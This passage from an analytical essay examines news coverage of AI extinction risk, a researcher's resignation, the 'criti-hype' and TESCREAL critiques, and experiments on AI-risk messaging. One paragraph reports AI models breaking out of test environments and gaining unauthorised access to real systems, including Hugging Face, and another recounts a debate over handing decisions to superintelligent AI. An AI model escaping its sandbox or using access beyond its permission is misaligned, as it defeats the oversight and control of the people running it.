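Other newspaper studies describe coverage that is neither apocalyptic nor ecstatic. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined three leading American dailies and found a cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. Articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between 2020 and 2023 that found less hype than critics had assumed. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026)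 rated 47% of 498 articles about AI in companies as positive and 32% as neutral. Business reporters have little reason to write about extinction, so this sample is better evidence of how widely coverage varies than of its average tone.

Nobody seems to have counted how often the news mentions immortality, mind uploading or a machine god. But one earlier study, cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), listed effective accelerationism among four main narratives in AI news, alongside existential risk, immediate social harms and a balance of risks. The positive headlines in Roe and Perkins's study were mostly about modest benefits, such as a four-day working week or a polite complaint to an airline. Most readers probably see far more about chatbots and jobs than about salvation, though a story about a church of AI could still affect their opinions if it is the one they remember.

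All of these samples end before the autumn of 2026, when extinction briefly became one of the biggest stories in the world.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

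The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with the researcher who had quit. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

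That evening Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball recounted the exchange a month later in a second article, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, for *Prospect*.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. By 13 September they had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, though one person can account for several views. Coxon gave interviews to CNN and PBS. Newspapers abroad looked for similar cases, and Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, presented him to Greek readers alongside nine other scientists who had resigned and issued warnings.

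Politicians and executives responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and told *Newsnight* that anyone who ignored such experts would be a "moron". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building AI. Lennard reported that by 14 September, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for AI development to slow down.

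Coxon's claims were narrower than many of the headlines. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure to compete, but, as Stanciuc pointed out, he did not say it was fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped. Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, said in an interview for Mills (2026), *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead but feared that it would.

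Reporters also rarely asked for the reasoning behind the numbers. Ball was dismayed that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%, which he thought Hubinger had "plucked out of thin air". A personal probability does not have to come from a count of past cases, and there are no past cases of human extinction to count. Axios explained that inside an AI company such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But a reporter could have asked Hubinger what would move his estimate to 1% or 50%, and readers would have learned more from his answer than from the number.

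When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to an incident from that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's model had got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and many reports described it as having "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a less dramatic account, in which OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for the test and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the model did something OpenAI had not intended and OpenAI had been careless.

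### Why people listened to a junior researcher

Almost nothing Coxon and Hubinger said was new. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had covered the danger in 2014. Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Musk had put it as high as 20%. Many AI researchers had given similar odds in the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cited, although not for extinction within a single decade. Many of Hubinger's colleagues would have found his estimate unremarkable, though it may have astonished Derbyshire.

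Coxon's rank doesn't explain the attention either. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, publicly criticised the company's attention to safety when he resigned in 2024. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread received 28 times as many views as Leike's criticism, which would give Leike about six million.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, AI researcher Lambert (2026) thinks that the audience had changed. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which people inside the AI safety community noticed but which soon burned out. After the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, people outside the industry began to think that AI might concern them. Lambert sees Coxon's resignation as a fairly ordinary event that happened at the right time. Ball similarly suggests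 that it was the last straw for people who were already uneasy.

Hubinger's reply probably mattered too, because a company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled much more easily than someone it currently employs to work on the problem. Axios described the warning as "vastly more explosive" once he had endorsed it. Broadcasters could then turn to Hinton, a Nobel laureate, to vouch for the claim. Readers who knew nothing about alignment could see that three people with different jobs and interests agreed.

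Coxon's plain style may also have helped. He did not talk about gods or the singularity, and he told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly". But Leike's posts had also been plain, so style can't explain the difference between the two.

A single case in which all these factors changed together can't show which one was the cause. Luck also plays a large part in what spreads on social media. Several other researchers had resigned over safety without causing a panic, and if one of their resignations had set off the panic instead, commentators would have found reasons for that too. View counts also don't measure how many people believed Coxon, which would take polls.

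The episode is a mildly encouraging example of the enthusiasts' effect on credibility. After years of talk about machine gods, broadcasters and at least one senator still gave a warning of extinction a serious hearing. The warning might have been heard sooner without that talk, but there is no way to tell from this episode.

### The suspicion that the warnings are advertising

Many people did not take the warnings at face value. Anthropic was weeks away from an initial public offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that people widely regarded Hubinger's post as either a terrible public relations mistake or calculated "fear marketing".

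The suspicion that alarm about a technology helps to promote it is older than Anthropic. Journalists had earlier noticed that alarm about Facebook's power to manipulate voters made the company look more useful to advertisers. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's claims about what its products can do but presents them as a threat instead of a promise. Weiss-Blatt's 2023 Techdirt article gives the example of the campaigner Tristan Harris, who had warned that social media designers could put unwanted thoughts into two billion people's heads. Vinsel objected that Harris had offered no evidence that they could.

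Weiss-Blatt applied the same idea to AI. She quoted the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that frightening customers is no problem for a company selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". She also accused Eliezer Yudkowsky and others of making panic itself their product because it brings them donations and attention.

After Coxon's resignation several writers revived the charge, but they did not all mean the same thing by it.

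Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of AI ending civilisation work as advertising whether or not anybody intends them to. He pointed out that investors have put enormous sums into companies whose business model is still speculative, and that those companies need the public to believe their products are extraordinarily powerful. In his account, the warnings make the products sound that powerful, and therefore easily capable of routine tasks such as handling work emails.

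Lennard was more concerned with what the warnings leave out. She declined to guess whether the executives were sincere, because either way, talk of extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid discussing known harms. She found the timing suspicious, since people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. The people who profit from AI would probably also profit from investment in AI safety.

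The linguist Emily Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball, who quotes her in *Prospect*, argues that journalists assumed the people who make AI must know best what it will do, and so let the industry set the terms of the debate. He blames a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding. He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated this myth and now believes it. He would answer these men by challenging this framing rather than arguing about percentages.

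Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger both acted in good faith, and that most such claims are not "purely cynical marketing ploys". But he also thinks alarm can become a kind of salesmanship, and he cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who warns that talk of existential threats may obscure present dangers, intentionally or not.

### Replies to the suspicion

Coxon had already written in his posts that "this is not a marketing stunt". Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if fear raised the value of the whole industry. But somebody who wanted to get rich from Anthropic's stock market debut would have waited two more months before denouncing the company. The timing is good evidence that Coxon is sincere,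 though it has no bearing on whether Altman or Amodei is.

Hubinger's reply would also be a strange advertisement. A customer might be impressed by a product's power but would probably not be reassured to learn that its maker has no plan for controlling the next version. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Serazio could answer that AI companies are courting investors who care more about power than safety. If so, the warnings should have raised the companies' value, but Lennard mentions that AI stocks had fallen in the days before she wrote. A few days' losses are weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons, but they don't support the idea that the warnings attract investors.

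Warnings about AI risk also predate the products, and people with nothing to sell share them. Bostrom's book came out eight years before ChatGPT. Hinton left Google before he began to campaign, and most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics. Weiss-Blatt's point about donations applies to some nonprofits, but a standard that strict would also disqualify critics who earn money from books and articles about AI's harms.

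Vinsel's objection to "criti-hype" is harder to answer because it concerns evidence rather than motives. A critic who knows about a model's abilities only from its maker's announcements is repeating the maker's claims, even if sincerely. Outside tests reduce this problem. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete don't rely on company announcements, and mathematicians can check a proof independently. But tests of present abilities can't confirm that a future system will kill anyone, so "criti-hype" is still a fair description of warnings that treat a company's forecasts about superintelligence as established fact.

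By 2024, warnings about existential risk had not drawn much news coverage away from AI's societal harms. In a 27-country study, seven times as many articles reported societal harms as existential ones. Coverage may have become less balanced in September 2026, but experiments have so far found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

A warning can be true even if it serves the speaker's interests. A company that sells flood insurance has a financial reason to warn that the river will rise, but that doesn't affect whether it will. Serazio accepts this about AI, writing that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence either way, and listeners need other evidence to judge the danger.

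Anyone who discounts the AI industry's warnings because of its interests should discount its promises at least as heavily. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, which Ball says leaves people who develop drugs staring into the distance. Google sells AI, and a cure for every disease is a more obvious sales pitch than extinction.

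## How opponents link the mainstream to the fringe, and how moderates respond

A news story can unintentionally lead readers to associate Geoffrey Hinton with a church of AI. Some people make such associations on purpose, so that doubts about the enthusiasts also count against warnings about AI risk. Critics on the left and investors in AI have both done this, though they disagree about who belongs to the fringe.

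### Critics who see a single ideology

In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres began writing about "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to superhuman machines or people improved by technology. Rationalism here means the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky's site LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason, and longtermists think effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

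Writing for general readers in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that all these movements hope for a future of abundance, immortality and space settlement, and see building superintelligence as the most direct way to get there. As that goal came closer, some members began to fear that the machine would destroy humanity and the promised future with it, while others, such as Marc Andreessen, thought this very unlikely. In Torres's account, Yudkowsky and Andreessen want the same future but disagree about how likely superintelligence is to cause extinction.

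Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the academic case in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They trace the wish to build AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They also argue that the people building AGI use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, not on a machine that is supposed to know everything.

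Other writers soon took up the idea. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board fired and reinstated Sam Altman, Doctorow (2023) wrote in *The real AI fight* that the two camps agreed about "something genuinely stupid". Ethan Zuckerman used the acronym in Prospect "in the same spirit" as its inventors. For a while, Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, thinks the critics are partly right. Yudkowsky and Andreessen do share assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all, when an effective altruist can worry about AI without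 wanting to become posthuman.

Torres's definition makes this mistake easy because it covers anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements. Someone who gives to a malaria charity on an effective altruist's advice and also posts on LessWrong could qualify, regardless of their views on immortality.

Brennan also thinks the disagreement is mostly about facts. Torres argues that longtermists fear extinction mainly because it would prevent trillions of future lives, and that this could lead them to sacrifice people alive today. But anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years has enough reason to worry without counting future people.

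In the June 2024 Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres accused the people who warn about AI of doing more than anyone else to start the race to build it. There is good evidence that they helped. Jaan Tallinn, who considers AI the biggest risk of the century, invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Demis Hassabis obtained $1.85 million for DeepMind from Peter Thiel after speaking at the Singularity Summit. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

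Torres concludes that governments should not listen to these people, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be captain. That may be a good reason to take advice from others, but it is no reason to doubt that AI is dangerous. Torres also wants the race to stop, and Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. The critique can therefore reduce trust in the people who warn about AI without reducing support for the restrictions they want.

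The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also link the two camps in their book *The AI Con* (2025). Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes their slogan, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". They write that nearly everyone who predicts doom thinks AI development is good on balance, and that many have built careers on it. They accept that some signatories of public statements about AI risk were sincere, but think others wanted investment for their companies or funding for their research centres. They advise readers to ignore both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts and look at who holds power now.

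Their description fits Altman and Elon Musk, who run AI companies. It fits Malo Bourgon, another of their examples, much less well, because he heads MIRI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. MIRI does need donations, but it would be strange for a booster to ask for a ban. They also assume the forecasts are wrong when they advise ignoring them, since ignoring a correct forecast would be unsafe.

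### The "cult" label

Some of the AI industry's allies have used a simpler label, "cult." In June 2023, a few months before his manifesto, Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that "AI risk" had "developed into a cult" and compared it to earlier apocalyptic sects. He also distinguished sincere believers from people who stood to profit from regulation, much as Bender and Hanna did later. Andreessen sees himself as the cult's opponent, but Torres puts him in the same movement as Yudkowsky.

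The label has some basis. Sam Bankman-Fried, once one of the best-known effective altruists, went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* reports that some effective altruists thought the fight over OpenAI's board might have hurt their reputation as badly as FTX's collapse did. A few AI safety experts have complained that their movement's jargon makes it sound like a cult.

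A cult usually has a leader whom members may not contradict, and it tends to isolate them from outsiders. The people who warn about AI include Nobel laureates, company executives, protesters and a senator, and they argue in public about how likely the danger is and what to do about it. The label "cult" might fit a small group such as the Zizians, but not an opinion that many researchers hold independently. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he had a financial interest in making the cult comparison, though that doesn't make him wrong.

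Clear examples of serving officials calling safety advocates a cult are harder to find. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company's interests, for example by keeping out competitors. This accusation is almost the opposite of Andreessen's, because cult members believe what they preach, while a company that exaggerates a danger to hurt its rivals does not. The two accusations can't easily both be true of the same person, though an opponent can use both against the movement as a whole.

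### Gupta's game with an AI safety group

Moderates can respond by distancing themselves from the people who embarrass them. Devashree Gupta's game helps show when this should work. In it, moderates choose whether to keep their distance, and then the authorities choose whether to concede. For example, a safety group might want a law requiring companies to test their most powerful models, while a radical group blocks office doors and demands a permanent ban on AGI. A government that can tell the two groups apart can pass the testing law and give the radicals nothing. But if the government refuses to pass the law and is too weak to suppress or ignore the movement, the safety group's supporters may conclude that polite requests don't work and turn to the radicals.

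The safety group's only reason to keep its distance from the fringe is that doing so may make the government more likely to concede. Distance never helps the group once the government's response is fixed. The group gets its law if the government concedes and loses if a strong government refuses, whether or not it has kept its distance. If a weak government refuses, the group loses only if it has kept its distance.

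An example with invented numbers shows how the group might choose. Suppose a strong government would concede to a united movement 10% of the time and to a separate safety group 40% of the time. A weak government would concede to a separate safety group 80% of the time, and a united movement would always beat a weak government, even without a concession. The group's chance of getting its law depends on how likely the government is to be strong.

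| Chance that the government is strong | Group keeps its distance | Group does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 82% |
| 40% | 64% | 64% |
| 90% | 44% | 19% |

Moderates gain more from distancing themselves from the fringe when the government has less to fear from the movement. Most governments can ignore protests as small as PauseAI's, so in this game AI safety groups currently do better by keeping their distance.

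The worst outcome for moderates, in which a weak government refuses and the radicals take over, may be rare. In a related set of models, Pierskalla found that governments too weak to repress protest have to compromise, even when the opposition is unsure how strong the government is. Moderates may also benefit from publicly distancing themselves from radicals, as Chenoweth and Schock recount they did in the Texas women's movement's campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015) examines that campaign and concludes that conflict within a movement can help it.

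The game leaves out several things that matter for AI. It lets the moderates decide whether they are distinct from the radicals, but in reality their audience decides. According to Haines's *Radical Flank Effects*, a group counts as radical or moderate depending on how legitimate outsiders find its aims, rhetoric and tactics. The game also has no player who can undo the moderates' choice, which is what critics try to do when they call the whole movement a cult.

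The game also doesn't account for how strong the radicals are. *Strength in Weakness* argues that weak radical groups make the centre of a movement look moderate by comparison, while strong ones damage its credibility and confuse its message. If so, a group as small as Stop AI may do moderates less harm than its tactics suggest.

Radicals can also influence the government directly. *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015) found that a violent radical flank made state repression more likely and more severe. *The Radical Flank Revisited*, a study of opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019, found that the radical flank effect hurt companies when regulators had wide discretion but reversed, benefiting companies, when regulators had little. A safety group might therefore need to know whether AI regulators will have wide discretion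 or be bound by a detailed statute.

Finally, the game models pressure on officials, not whether they believe the warning. An official who doubts that superintelligence is possible won't find the warning more convincing because a safety group has denounced somebody. The game also doesn't fit the AI enthusiasts, because they don't share the safety group's demands. The group would probably lose few supporters by disowning a church of AI, so that is safer than disowning fellow protesters.

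### What Dario Amodei says about prophets

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has tried to distance himself from people who prophesy either paradise or doom from AI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes how AI might improve health, reduce poverty and strengthen democracy. He begins by explaining why he had said so little about these benefits. One reason is that he dislikes hearing AI executives and people who warn about AI risk talk as if each were "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms".

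Another reason Amodei gives is "sci-fi" baggage, such as uploaded minds, space exploration and "general cyberpunk vibes". He thinks this tone makes people take claims about AI less seriously, even if the technologies are possible, because it suggests a fantasy for a small subculture. This is close to the claim that techno-utopian rhetoric harms credibility, but Amodei is worried about the credibility of AI's benefits and offers only his own impression.

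Amodei changed the style of the forecast much more than its content. The same essay says that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields could arrive as early as 2026 and might speed up major biology discoveries tenfold or more. Amodei calls his own predictions "radical", and he took the essay's title from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over everyone. The disclaimers left at least one reader unconvinced. Continuations' *machina deus* describes a religious longing beneath the essay's "veneer of rational argument".

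Amodei turned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay from January 2026 that he shared in advance with Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He asks readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he means both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He writes that when worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. He says they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He adds in a footnote that prophecies of salvation and of doom are unhelpful for much the same reasons.

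Amodei rejects the certainty of the people he calls doomers, as well as their style. He thinks pessimists mistake a "vague conceptual argument" about why AI would seek power for proof that it will. But he accepts that AI systems behave unpredictably, that some could become persistently destructive, and that the danger to humanity is real.

Amodei says a backlash was inevitable, and that the subject became polarised until politicians could agree on nothing. By 2025, he writes, the opportunities of AI, not its risks, were driving many political decisions. The essay gives little evidence for this strong causal claim about rhetoric and credibility, and there are other possible explanations. A new president took office in the same period, and Amodei himself later says that even the simplest restrictions struggle to pass because there is so much money in AI. He also notes that the public, unlike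 policymakers, still seemed very concerned. If alarming language had discredited the warnings generally, the public should have lost interest too.

Distancing had brought Anthropic few concessions by then. Amodei writes that the company had campaigned for limits on chip exports and for "judicious regulation", and that American policymakers had largely rejected both. In Gupta's terms, a strong government had refused concessions to a moderate that had kept its distance. It is also hard to write about powerful AI without sounding like a prophet. Amodei calls its arrival a "rite of passage" and ends by saying that humanity's survival will depend on its "spirit" and "soul".

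### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Ten months later, critics accused Amodei's own company, Anthropic, of wanting a machine god. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and on 25 November Mills reported in Axios that many people at the company thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, and that executives elsewhere were pushing back. Her sources said some employees agreed that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it.

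The argument for handing decisions to AI starts with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that machines drive more safely than people, letting people drive means more people die. If AI also became better at curing diseases and preventing disasters, keeping humans in charge of those decisions could seem irrational or even unethical. Critics replied that this was a slippery slope toward people giving up their free will.

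Mills supported her report with quotations from Amodei. In February he had told *The New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". In his 2024 essay, he had described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources to people, perhaps by rules derived from human values. But Mills also quoted him as saying that in many cases people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. The most striking evidence was a slide several years old, made public in a lawsuit, that described the better world the company hoped to build as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

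Rival executives had already spoken up for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball of OpenAI extended the charge from one company to the AI safety field, telling Mills that the expectation of a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though he added that not everyone who held it welcomed the prospect.

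Amodei replied on X the same day that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposed letting AI govern society but distinguished this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought automating such tasks was often desirable and would save many lives, but that society might have to slow or stop this automation to protect jobs or to keep AI from building its successors without enough supervision. Axios stood by its report.

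Amodei then accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He complained that they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

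Altman and Amodei agreed more than their quarrel suggested. Both called handing society over to AI a "terrible idea", and both run companies that sell increasingly independent AI. The Axios report shows that Amodei wants to give AI more authority over some dangerous tasks, but this falls well short of surrendering free will. The slide is weak evidence of what Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees believe today. The anonymous accounts of staff opinion are better evidence, although nobody outside the company can tell how many employees hold these views.

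A person can warn about losing control of AI and still consistently hope to hand it some decisions eventually, just as someone can refuse a ride from a drunk driver and still take taxis. Anthropic says it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. But the distinction between losing control and choosing to delegate is harder to remember than a slide about a god in a box. Someone who has seen the slide may conclude that the company's warnings are insincere, or that the company is itself the danger.

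The charge was especially useful to Anthropic's competitors because they could use the company's own warning against it. Anthropic had told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its rivals could now present themselves as the defenders of human control. They may also have been sincere. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated with talk of a handover because they feared it was adding to a public backlash against AI as a whole. That week Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a possible presidential candidate, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

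Some AI safety advocates were distancing themselves from Anthropic at the same time. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI, and Jacob Coxon spoke to them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew thought it the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A public break like this makes it harder to dismiss the researchers' warnings as advertising for Anthropic. It also leaves the company with fewer allies when rivals accuse it of utopianism.

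No published poll or study seems to have measured whether the dispute changed anyone's opinion of Anthropic or of AI risk. The surveys Castro cites, on data centres and AI oversight, were not designed to measure the dispute's effect. Anthropic's shares fell below their first-day price on 25 November, but they had been unsteady since they began trading. No government is known to have changed a policy because of the dispute, and no published experiment seems to have tested the effect of the "TESCREAL" or "cult" labels.

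The closest evidence comes from the experiments on radical agendas, in which people rejected an extreme group without thinking worse of a moderate one. But those groups had different names and members. In November 2026 the utopian slide and the warning about extinction came from the same company, so readers had much less reason to judge them separately.

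## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Several teams have tested messages about AI by showing different texts to different people and comparing their answers. Most wanted to know which harms worry people, rather than whether techno-utopian rhetoric, such as that of an AI church, makes warnings less credible. Their results still matter here, because such rhetoric can only reduce the credibility of a warning that people would otherwise have believed.

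### Whether people believe a warning of extinction

The largest experiments tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and all the others were American. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read none. All groups then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter, though not every experiment included all three questions.

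The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale. Ratings on that scale rose by 0.31, only about 3% of its range, and the increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

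Reading about extinction mostly did not reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened (by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale) but also thought them more likely (by 0.36). After adjustment, the first difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051) and the second was not significant (P = 0.37). Neither difference appeared in the larger third experiment. If talk of extinction does distract people from present harms, the effect is too small or too inconsistent to have appeared in more than one of these experiments.

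Participants also thought existential risks would have about as much impact as present harms, which is odd because extinction would kill everyone. Some may have pictured something milder, so a higher rating for "catastrophe" does not necessarily mean a stronger belief in extinction.

Longer texts can change some opinions a good deal. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The Bayes factors, which measure the strength of the evidence by how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another, were about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second.

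The evidence was inconclusive, though, on whether the same readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI, which is much closer to the core of the warning. The questions about control differed before and after the reading, which may have hidden a change.

The most dramatic figure comes from a 13-minute talk that Nate Soares of MIRI gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

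The rise looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range each time. The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the argument.

| Had heard about the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
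|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) This pattern fits Schwarz and Bless's model, in which a striking example matters less to people who know more. The last row is weak evidence because it is based on two people.

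The event had no control group, and the audience had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title. The audience's median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two people reporting the results. The event does suggest that an uncompromising speaker doesn't necessarily put newcomers off, but people put off by the title would not have attended.

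Experts' views were also hard to change in another experiment. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned each AI expert he surveyed one of four readings. A piece by Stuart Russell, the textbook author, explained the alignment problem. One by Bill Joy warned about self-replicating machines and other technologies. An excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* described a vivid near-future scenario. The baseline was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

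The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, such as whether people overstate catastrophic risks. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance, and the four readings had similar effects. Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could have reliably detected only a large difference between texts. The experts rated Russell's text the most convincing, so they might find a calm colleague more persuasive than a dramatic scenario.

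### Believing, ranking and acting

Campaigners who test messages have been more pessimistic about how well warnings of extinction work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to learn which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four random messages and chose the most and least compelling.

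Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

Because this method forces people to choose among messages, a message can come last even if everyone finds it convincing. The test measures the order of the messages and the gaps between them, but not whether any of them would persuade someone who read only that message.

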